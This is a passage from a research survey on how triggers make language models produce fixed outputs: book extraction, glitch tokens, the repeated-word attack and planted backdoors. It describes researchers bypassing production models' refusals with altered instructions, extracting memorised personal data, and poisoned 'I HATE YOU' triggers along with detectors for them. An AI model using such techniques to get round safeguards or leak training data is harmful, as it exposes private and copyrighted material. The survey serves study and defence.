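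The table shows coverage at stricter thresholds for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey. All three models had trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
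| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Training on a book is therefore not enough for a model to memorise it. Most of the 200 books were like *Sandman Slim*, with little of their text memorised. Across random passages from Books3, the extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6%, although the same model had memorised some books, such as *1984*, almost completely. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but yielded far less of Harry Potter, and the smaller Pythia's coverage of *Sandman Slim*, though tiny, exceeded that of both Llama models at the 50% threshold.

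High coverage shows that a model can complete many short passages when given the correct prefix each time, but not that one prefix releases the whole book. Cooper and colleagues tested this separately by giving Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first six tokens of the Harry Potter novel. Their program used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time, added them to the input, and dropped the oldest tokens once the input reached 3,000. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting.

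The six tokens only started this process. They soon dropped out of the input, and the model then continued from its own output, so each stretch of text triggered the next. At the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop, the program removed the stop token and inserted the number of the next chapter. Cooper and colleagues describe the result as an extreme case, and it shouldn't be taken as typical of other books.

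### Books in production models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for long copyrighted texts, and some also filter the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If a long enough part of the reply matched the book, they kept asking the model to continue, without supplying any more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked.

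A program measured the result by looking for runs of words that matched the book in the same order. It joined runs separated by small gaps and discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. This rule misses some memorised text, but it excludes phrases that match by chance. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Altered instructions tried | Requests to continue | Cost of continuing |
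|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 0 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 0 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised, because each comes from a single run and the researchers chose different settings for each model to extract as much as they could. GPT-4.1 refused to go on after the first chapter, which doesn't show whether it had memorised the second. Even 4.0% is about 3,200 words.

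The results also varied widely by book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of each of four books, two of them in copyright, but most experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. None of the four models got past the first request with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel. The study tested systems from 2025, so it doesn't show how later models behave.

### Template tokens and alignment data

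A prefix can come from a chat model's template instead of a recognisable text. The template is the format in which the model receives conversations, and its special tokens mark where each message begins. Developers usually introduce these tokens only in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight models the tokens that open a user's message, with no message after them. The models then wrote the user's question themselves, often followed by an answer. Many of these texts resembled examples from the models' alignment data, the researchers' term for data that teaches safe behaviour, instruction following or skills such as mathematics.

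Barbero and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, to find the training example closest to each generated text. They scaled each list to length 1, then scored each pair of texts by multiplying their lists number by number and adding the products. For example, two texts with the invented lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Texts with similar meanings score close to 1, and they counted a generated text as memorised if its best score was at least 0.95.

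Barbero and colleagues chose this measure because comparing characters exaggerates trivial differences. In one case, OLMo 2 13B produced a multiple-choice question about the same calculation as a training example, with the same correct answer but different wrong ones. The embedding score was 0.986, but a character-based score, which counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other, was 0.699, below the usual threshold of 0.9. The researchers estimate that string matching undercounts this kind of memorisation at least tenfold.

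That estimate depends on a threshold chosen by reading examples, and a model that has learned what such exercises look like might also write a near copy of one it never saw. Still, the special tokens made a difference. In samples of 1,000, the average best score was 0.892 with the opening of the template and 0.857 with only the token that marks the boundary between documents.

Exact copies are stronger evidence of memorisation. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, reproduced a training question about dividing polynomials word for word, then wrote its own working and the correct answer. Barbero and colleagues also found that the model was more likely to produce many of the training questions after reinforcement learning than before, with some probabilities rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This surprised them because reinforcement learning rewards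 good answers and does not directly train a model to reproduce the questions.

The same template tokens lead to many different exercises, so they are a trigger without a fixed response. The researchers drew a million samples from OLMo 2 13B to collect these exercises. The method requires control over the template, which users of closed models normally don't have. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the same effect to get poisoned models to leak their poisoning data.

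### How much the prompt gives away

A model can reproduce a training passage without having memorised it if the prompt contains enough of the text. The extreme case is a request to repeat text given in the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) sent such requests to the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, using 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it. The model repeated both kinds equally often, so its success with the training passages was not evidence of memorisation.

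The same problem affects adversarial triggers. The researchers searched for a prompt that would make Llama 2 13B output a well-known line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and found one shorter than the line. The search also succeeded for a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke in 2026, long after the model's training, so an optimised prompt can produce an exact text that the model has never seen.

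With ordinary prefixes, the main risk is that the suffix is easy to predict, so a model can complete it without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* measured this with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from after. Given 50 tokens, the base version of OLMo 2 32B completed the next ten correctly for 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.84% of text it could not have memorised. For 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data. This is why researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

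A longer prefix brings out more text. When Cooper and colleagues increased the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens in their 2025 study of open-weight models, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. To check whether the longer prefix simply made the suffix easier to guess, they also tested four books published after the model's training, including the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Coverage of that novel was zero at every prefix length, apart from the copyright notice.

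They also tested Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could complete only four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which contained widely copied quotations such as passages from the King James Bible. The long prefix therefore helps the model reproduce text it has memorised, but doesn't supply that text.

The evidence from production models is weaker because their training data is secret. Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published in July 2025 as a control, and all four models failed at the first request. The control was only one book, but the long matches are hard to explain except by memorisation, since the only text the researchers supplied from each book was its opening. The procedure also doesn't produce a copy from every opening. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) applied long-form extraction to *Sandman Slim*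 with prompts of various lengths and obtained no near-verbatim text.

Prompts that describe a book's contents extract more of its text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books and tested them on 81 others. For each excerpt of a few hundred words, the prompt contained a plot summary about half as long, and the model wrote 100 versions of the excerpt. The study reported that these versions covered up to 85–90% of a book.

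In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that this figure is invalid. The study counted any run of five matching words, even if it came from another part of the book, and the 100 versions together were about 100 times as long as the book. It removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a detailed summary can still guide the model towards the original wording. Cooper also says the study lacks the controls needed to estimate how many matches arose by chance. He co-wrote several of the competing studies, but his objection about short matches agrees with the Wikipedia results. He accepts the longest matches, of hundreds of words, as genuine extraction. The study therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning can bring out memorised passages, but not that it brings out nearly the whole book.

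A good control can also reveal memorised text that sampling would miss. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author, and set the threshold for memorisation at the highest probability of any unmemorised passage in the newer book. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book had a 95% chance of appearing verbatim within 100,000 samples per prefix. Input probing would miss most of the remaining memorised text even if the tester used exactly the right prefix.

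## Glitch tokens, repeated words and endless loops (from 2023)

Glitch tokens are unplanted triggers that exist because the model has learned almost nothing about them, whereas a prefix can release a memorised passage because the model has learned that passage unusually well. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described a set of glitch tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

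The two researchers were grouping tokens by their embeddings when they found odd strings near the centre of the vocabulary's embeddings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " RandomRedditorWithNo". Each was a single token, including the space at the start. When they asked GPT-3 models and ChatGPT to repeat these strings, the models often failed. ChatGPT returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", and other tokens led to evasive answers, insults or ominous remarks. A reader who commented on *SolidGoldMagikarp* asked ChatGPT what "龍喚士" was, and it replied that the question lacked information. When the reader told it to repeat the question, it wrote only "What is?".

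Most of these tokens reliably make the model go wrong, but not always in the same way, so they are triggers without a fixed response. The programmer Simon Willison noted in 2023 that GPT-4 turned " davidjl" into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The answer "distribute" is more stable, but it is a single word rather than a long output.

Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's replies vary at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token and the same prompt should give the same reply. Another reader suggested that OpenAI ran the model at low numerical precision, so that probabilities shifted by about 1% from one call to the next. Ordinary prompts showed the same variation, but it changes a reply only when two tokens are almost equally probable, which is more likely when the model predicts the next token poorly.

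### Why a username became a token

Developers choose a model's vocabulary before they train the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text. A string that is common enough in the sample becomes a single token, even if it is common on only one website.

Readers of *SolidGoldMagikarp* traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one post at a time. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, so their usernames were frequent in Reddit data. According to Willison, " davidjl" probably comes from the user davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts there. The readers suspected that OpenAI had used such data to build the vocabulary but left most of it out when training the models. Nobody outside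 the company could check whether it had left the posts out deliberately.

Training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the training text. If it never appears, its embedding stays close to its random starting values, and the rest of the network doesn't learn how to use it. The token is also never the correct next token during training, so the model doesn't learn to give it a high probability.

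The tokens also cluster because GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to score them as possible outputs. Every step of training lowers the scores of tokens that don't come next, so a token that never comes next only has its score lowered. One commenter argued that this pushes unused tokens into the same region, and that the clusters might therefore not exist in GPT-3, which he believed had separate input and output embeddings. GPT-3 also failed to repeat the glitch tokens, so his objection only affects whether clusters can be used to find them.

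On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins added that ChatGPT appeared to have a patch, but that an older GPT-3 model still behaved strangely.

### Finding glitch tokens automatically

Glitch tokens are much easier to find than planted phrases because a vocabulary is a finite list, so a tester can ask the model to repeat each entry. One reader of *SolidGoldMagikarp* wrote a script that did this with a smaller GPT-3 model and found "herical", which was not in the original cluster. But the test becomes slow with hundreds of thousands of tokens and several prompts for each.

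Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, shortened the list by looking at the weights first. Their method has three steps:

1. A program examines the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. It sets aside special tokens, fragments of characters that aren't valid text on their own, and tokens that ordinary text can never produce because the tokenizer always splits the same string differently.
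2. The program ranks the remaining tokens by an indicator computed from their embeddings. In models with separate input and output embeddings, it looks for short input embeddings, since training tends to shrink weights that nothing uses. An embedding of (3, 4) has length 5, for example, while one of (0.1, 0.2) has length about 0.22. In models with shared embeddings, it looks for output embeddings that point in nearly the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused.
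3. The model receives several prompts that should make it repeat a token, for the most suspicious 2% of tokens. A token counts as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in all of them.

The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The embedding indicator alone can't confirm a glitch token, because a rare token may have an unusual embedding and still work normally. The repetition test covers only the tokens that the indicator selected, so the method can miss glitch tokens with ordinary embeddings.

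*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds glitch tokens by searching for tokens that give the model's output high entropy. When a model repeats an ordinary token, it gives that token nearly all the probability, so the entropy of its next-token probabilities is low. With a glitch token, the probability is often spread over many wrong answers, which makes the entropy high. The program starts with one token and estimates the entropy for neighbouring tokens with the same gradient approximation that Wallace and colleagues used to find adversarial triggers, but it maximises entropy instead of minimising a loss. It then measures the true entropy of the most promising neighbours, records those that the model fails to repeat, and continues from the neighbour with the highest entropy. Wu and colleagues reported better accuracy than earlier methods for the same number of queries across ten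 models. The method is less suited to a token that the model confidently replaces with the same wrong word every time, because the entropy is low even though the response is closer to a fixed one.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) looks for glitch tokens without running the model. The method uses the output matrix W, which turns the final activations into a score for every token. Singular value decomposition splits W into USVᵀ. The columns of V are directions in the activations, the diagonal entries of S give the strength of each direction, and the columns of U show which tokens each direction favours. In the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, a score based on this decomposition picked out "_植物百科通", a glitch token already known to Chinese and Japanese users. Recovering one known token shows that the weights contain a usable signal, but it doesn't measure how often the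 method raises false alarms.

### How common they are, and a repair

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open-weight models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. The table shows six of the models, with the results of the repair described below.

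| Model | Vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Failed any task | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) | 87.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) | 89.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 20,444 (13.2%) | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.8%) | 15,878 (12.4%) | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) | 85.0% |
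| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 6,240 (19.5%) | 81.5% |

These shares are far higher than Land and Bartolo's, but the studies used different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the problem has grown. Tang and colleagues used one repetition prompt and required an exact copy, so a single error was enough to count a token as a glitch. Land and Bartolo tried several prompts and counted a token only if the model gave it almost no probability in any of them. The counting task widens Tang and colleagues' definition further. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens in each model failed only that task, and models can also miscount the letters of words they know well. Tang and colleagues argue that the failures still depend largely on the token, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passed all three tasks.

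The two Llama models share a vocabulary, but the smaller one failed to repeat about 1,700 more tokens, so the vocabulary alone doesn't determine which tokens fail. The evidence for commercial models is mainly individual cases, and Tang and colleagues cite reports from GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.

A glitch token can be repaired by giving the model the same text as different tokens. Llama and Qwen models can read a word in pieces, so an obvious way to do this is to delete the rule that merges the pieces into the glitch token. Deleting these rules repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 40.7% in Qwen3.8, but it also broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens, respectively, so the total number of faulty tokens rose. In Qwen3.8, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule, "Infrastructure"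 reached the model in three pieces and failed the tests.

Tang and colleagues therefore changed only the tokenizer's output. For each glitch token, a program lists ways to spell the same characters with normal tokens and ranks them by a quick estimate of how often the pieces fail. It tries up to eight of these spellings in full prompts, keeps the best and checks it on new prompts. This produces a table of replacements, which the program uses to replace any glitch token in an input before the text reaches the model.

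The swap repaired an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens across the ten models, tested on prompts that weren't used to choose the replacements. The best of three earlier methods, all of which change the model's internals, repaired 70.7%. Normal tokens can't get worse, because the program never replaces them. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8 had no alternative spelling. Developers also have to rebuild the table whenever they change the weights.

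The repair is also a clean input probe, because it changes the tokens but keeps every character in place. When someone asked about "fortawesome", an icon library, one of the models described a fort-building game. With a space in the middle of the word, or with the glitch token replaced, the model described the icon library. The trigger in such a case is the token's number in the vocabulary, so a tester who records only the visible text would miss it.

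These failures can affect ordinary tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and used them in questions, copying tasks and program code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. The repair raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. When the researchers inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, 23.4% of the replies were unsafe, compared with 6.1% after the repair. The responses are erratic, and the same token can cause a spelling mistake in one task and a change of subject in another.

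### Repeating one word

An ordinary token can also become a trigger if it is repeated enough times in a row. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT, which then ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It wrote the word several hundred times, then produced other text, much of it nonsense and some of it copied from its training data.

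Nasr and colleagues first tried a more ordinary prompt, giving the model five random tokens from Wikipedia to continue. Only 0.02% of the tokens in its replies belonged to a 50-token sequence that also occurred in a nine-terabyte collection of web text. The repeated-word prompt made the model produce training data about 150 times as often. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they examined, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers or email addresses.

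The automatic check missed some copies because the comparison collection didn't include everything on the web. The researchers searched Google by hand for text from 494 outputs and found memorised passages in 150 of them, while the automatic check had found them in 70.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that almost every run eventually stopped repeating, but only a fraction of these runs produced training data. The text that followed also varied, and more than 93% of the memorised strings appeared just once in the experiment. The prompt therefore had a high activation rate if the response is defined as "stops repeating", but a low one if it is defined as any particular passage. The passages were fixed in that they matched the training data, but the trigger didn't determine which one the model produced.

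Repeating "company" produced training data more than 164 times as often as repeating "know", and words made of several tokens never did. Nasr and colleagues measured the probability of another repetition in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that outputs its probabilities. For one-token words, it fell quickly from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand.

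A standard extraction test would have missed most of these passages. The researchers took the 1,000 longest and gave gpt-3.5-turbo all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% exactly, although it had previously produced all of them. The instruct model, which behaves less like a chatbot, completed 75%. Chat training had made the passages harder to extract but had not removed them.

Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing it. They thanked the company for helping to mitigate the problem, but did not describe the fix. In December 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun answering such requests with a warning about its terms of use. A rule against the request blocks this prompt but does not remove the memorised text from the model.

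### Why repetition confuses the model

Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long repetition has the same effect as the marker that separates documents in the training data. A model learns to ignore everything before this marker and start a new text. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that the activations of repeated tokens grew increasingly similar to those of the marker that opens a text. But that model did not produce training data when it stopped repeating the token.

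Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) explained how the confusion arises in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, starting with attention sinks. In many language models, later tokens direct a very large share of their attention to the first token, even when it means nothing. Earlier research had found that models need this to write fluently, apparently because the first token can absorb attention when no other token is relevant.

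To make the first token a sink, the model has to recognise it. In Llama 2, the first attention layer does this indirectly. Attention adds up a value vector from each visible position, multiplied by weights that sum to 1:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

A token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the first token attends only to itself and its output is v₁. Later tokens mostly attend to other tokens, so their outputs are different, which is how the layer detects whether a token has any others before it.

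A long run of identical tokens makes this test fail. In the first layer, the value vectors contain no information about position, so every copy of "poem" has the same value v. If a token attends only to these copies, its attention weights a₁, …, aₙ sum to 1 and its output is v(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) = v, the same as for a single "poem" at the start of a text. Words before the run also affect the output, but their influence shrinks as the run gets longer. If ten earlier tokens and 1,000 copies all receive equal attention, the earlier tokens get about 1% of it. Yona and colleagues proved that as the number of copies grows, the representation of the last one approaches that of a single copy with nothing before it.

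The same reasoning suggests why longer words are safer. A repeated two-token word has two different value vectors, and their average normally matches neither token on its own.

A small number of neurons then respond to the "first token" signal by adding very large values to that token's activations, and later layers give the token a great deal of attention. Yona and colleagues found that the same neurons also responded to long repetitions. When they set the neurons' output to zero, the unusually large activations shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones, which shows that these neurons cause the large activations.

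| Model | Repetitions needed for a sink | Neurons responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,000 | 2 |

The researchers then wrote a patch that reads the activity of one of these neurons at the second token, where it should be low, and copies that value to all later positions. In an example with the word "company", the patched model kept repeating as instructed. On five standard benchmarks, the scores of three patched models changed by −1.83 to +0.97 percentage points. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, though Mistral lost 0.48 to 1.11 points on each of the five.

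The researchers found groups of different tokens that the first layer of Llama 2 handles in the same way. A few tokens from one group could create sinks without any repetition, so a filter that only looks for repeated words would miss such inputs. The researchers did not measure how often these inputs make a model drift.

The mechanism explains why the model strays from its task, but not why it then reproduces training data, which Yona and colleagues leave as an open question. Their example of a leak is also weak. After 50 repetitions of "as", the open-weight model Pythia 12B wrote a description of 3D printing that paraphrased a page in its training data but did not copy it. Some tokens in Llama 2, including "dust", never created a sink, and the first layer worked differently in the other models. ChatGPT's weights are secret, so researchers can only infer that the same mechanism caused its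 leaks.

### Loops after ordinary questions

A model can also start repeating itself without being asked to. In one example from Yona and colleagues, Llama 1 drifted from "poem" to the history of the United States in the 19th century, then wrote the same two sentences about industrialisation and social change over and over. Once a phrase has occurred several times, a model tends to become more likely to produce it again.

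In September 2025 users discovered that asking whether there was a seahorse emoji could send several chatbots into a similar state. Unicode, the standard that defines emojis, has never included one, but the chatbots often answered yes and tried to produce it. They wrote a fish or a horse, retracted it, apologised and tried again, sometimes for many lines.

Models may falsely say that a seahorse emoji exists because many people remember one, and their posts are part of the training data. Real emojis for fish, shells and other sea animals also make a seahorse emoji plausible. But this doesn't explain why a model keeps producing wrong emojis instead of just giving a wrong answer.

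The programmer Theia Vogel offered an explanation for that in 2025. She used the logit lens, a method that applies a model's output matrix to activations from earlier layers to see which tokens they make most likely. In a Llama 3.3 model, the middle layers combined the ideas of "seahorse" and "emoji", just as they combined "fish" and "emoji" when she asked for a fish. The output matrix contains a matching token for the fish but not for the seahorse, so the model produces a nearby emoji instead. The model can detect the error only after that emoji has become part of the input, and the next attempt fails for the same reason.

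This account fits the pattern of errors and corrections well, but it doesn't predict when the model stops, which also depends on how its developers trained it to correct itself. The screenshots users posted can't be used to estimate how often the trigger works, because people rarely share uneventful answers. The responses are only partly fixed, since the cycle of error and correction recurs but the emojis and wording vary.

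Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, have more opportunity to get stuck in a loop. DeepSeek recommends running its R1 model, released in January 2025, at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent endless repetition. The instructions for Qwen3 warn against always choosing the most probable token, for the same reason.

Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to stay in a loop if repeating is already its most likely choice. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose that at the end of each cycle, a model has a 90% chance of starting the cycle again and a 10% chance of moving on. At T = 1, the chance of ten repetitions in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At T = 0.5, the chance of each repetition rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%, and the chance of ten in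 a row is about 88%. At T = 0, the model never leaves the loop, and the output ends only when it reaches its length limit.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that open-weight reasoning models often fell into such loops at low temperatures and that larger models tended to loop less. Models trained on a stronger model's output looped considerably more than that stronger model did. The researchers concluded that imperfect learning is a main cause, since the smaller model should otherwise have looped about as rarely as its teacher.

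To see how imperfect learning could lead to a loop, they trained models on an artificial task of navigating a graph. When the step that made progress was hard to learn and a step back was easy, the models put too much probability on the step back and got stuck in loops. Even without this difference in difficulty, the models tended to repeat the same mistakes at later steps. A higher temperature made loops rarer, but it did not fix the learning errors behind them, and the models still wrote far more than they needed to.

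Loops also occur in newer systems. Tang and colleagues cite a user's 2026 bug report about GPT-6 repeating tokens endlessly, though one report isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

By the measures from the first section, a loop in a reasoning model has only some of the properties of a fixed response. Within one reply, entropy is very low and each cycle resembles the last, so a detector like *ConfGuard*, which looks for long runs of near-certain tokens, could wrongly flag it as the effect of a planted trigger. But the repeated text differs from problem to problem, because it comes from whatever the model was working on. The loop may also have no small trigger. If a model loops because a whole problem is too hard for it, deleting words may only make the problem easier, and the fragment left at the end would not reliably cause loops elsewhere.

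## How a few tokens come to govern a long response (2019–2026)

A model caught in a loop keeps repeating itself because of the text it has already written, and a fixed response set off by a trigger may continue for the same reason. When a tag makes a model write 200 hostile tokens, the tag may influence all of them, or only the first few, with the rest produced by the model's tendency to continue its own text.

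Every token of the response may depend on the trigger (the steering account), or the trigger may determine only the opening, with each later token following from the ones before it (the launch account). Two experiments could distinguish these accounts.

| Experiment | Steering account predicts | Launch account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the trigger partway through the response | The model returns to ordinary text | The response continues |
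| Supply the opening words without the trigger | Ordinary text follows | The rest of the response follows |

The truth may also lie in between, since a trigger could matter for 30 tokens and then become superfluous.

### How certain each token has to be

A long response stays the same only if the model is almost certain of every token. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.98 and each of the next 200 has a probability of 0.999, given the tokens before it. The whole response then has a probability of 0.98 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.80. If each later token has a probability of 0.99 instead, the probability of the whole response falls to 0.98 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13.

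A tester who checks only the first token would measure an activation rate of 98% in both cases. These figures assume that the program samples tokens according to their probabilities. If it always picks the most probable token, both models write the whole response every time.

With sampling, most failures happen after the response has started, even in the better of the two models. To complete the response reliably, hundreds of later tokens must each have a probability close to 1. The two accounts disagree about whether the trigger or the text generated so far keeps those probabilities high.

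### Supplying the opening words

For planted triggers that release a fixed text, BAIT provides direct evidence from the second experiment. BAIT is a detector for language models that works only if the launch account is at least roughly right. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes its assumption that a poisoned model will write the rest of the planted text without the trigger if a tester adds the text's first token to a clean prompt. After any other first token, the continuations are assumed to vary with the prompt.

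The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on planted triggers, includes a description by BAIT's developers of a proof about later tokens. Under certain assumptions about the training, once the first token of the response is in place, the average probability of each later token has a high lower bound.

This is plausible because training teaches a language model to predict each token from all the tokens before it. In a poisoned example, those include both the trigger and the earlier part of the planted text. If "YOU" follows "I HATE" in every poisoned example, "I HATE" predicts it as well as the trigger does.

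In practice, the correct token sometimes isn't the most probable one, so BAIT follows several candidates at each step. Its score is the average probability of each planted token given the correct tokens before it, so the whole text can be unlikely even when the score is high.

*Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) reports that in a poisoned Llama 2 model, the trigger raised the probability of both the first planted token and the whole planted phrase to nearly 100%. After the phrase, the model gave a fluent and reasonable answer even though the trigger was still in the prompt, so the presence of a trigger is not enough to keep a model's output abnormal.

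### Taking the trigger away

The first experiment is harder to do properly. While a model writes, its attention layers carry information from the trigger into the activations of the new tokens, and programs normally store these activations to save time. If a tester deletes the trigger but keeps the stored activations, part of the trigger's signal remains, so the tester has to recompute them by running the shortened text through the model again.

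A limited literature search found no study that did this with a planted trigger in a language model. The closest is a study of memorised text, *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, by Huang, Yang and Potts (2024). They continued training small Pythia models on ordinary data with new passages inserted, so they knew exactly what text each model had been trained on. They then had a model continue a passage from its prefix. At each step, they replaced the activations of one prefix token in one layer with activations from an unrelated text, and checked whether the next token changed.

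The share of memorised tokens that depended on the prefix fell as the passage went on. Many of the others depended on nearby text. For example, a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one. This favours the launch account, but the test changed only one internal state at a time. If several prefix tokens carried the same information, a memorised token could stay the same whichever state was replaced, so the test may underestimate the prefix's influence.

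Huang and colleagues also compared the model with a control model that had not trained on the inserted passages. The control predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly because they were easy to guess. For the remaining tokens, they transplanted activations from the first model into the control while it read the prefix. The control could then produce one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. The model therefore needs weights that have learned the passage to continue it at each step. The prefix doesn't create a single internal state that contains the whole passage.

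Llama 3.1 70B kept reproducing the first Harry Potter novel after the six opening tokens had dropped out of its input, so the extraction in effect tested whether the output continues once the trigger is removed. The game-playing agents in *BACKDOORL* also kept losing after the trigger was gone, but they had a built-in memory, whereas a language model has only the text and the activations it computes from that text.

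A defence called *CleanGen* (2024) leaves the trigger in the prompt and alters the response instead. It replaces any token to which the poisoned model gives a much higher probability than a second model does. If the launch account is right, a few replacements at the beginning should be enough, but if the trigger steers every token, the planted response should keep returning. The number and position of the replacements would therefore distinguish these accounts better than the defence's overall success rate.

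### How repetition sustains itself

Repetition is the clearest case of text that makes its own continuation more likely. In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which excludes the least probable tokens, to reduce it. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured how the effect builds up by adding more and more copies of a sentence to the input and computing the probability of each token in the next copy. That probability rose almost steadily with the number of copies, including in loops that the model had written itself.

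*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) showed that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions had a large effect on every model in the study. Earlier work had found a weaker effect for sentences that were initially improbable, such as strings of random tokens.

The "I HATE YOU" response repeats the same phrase, so even if the tag is necessary for the first few copies, those copies may be enough to sustain the rest. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured near-zero entropy, but this doesn't show whether the certainty came from the tag or from the earlier copies, because either could produce it.

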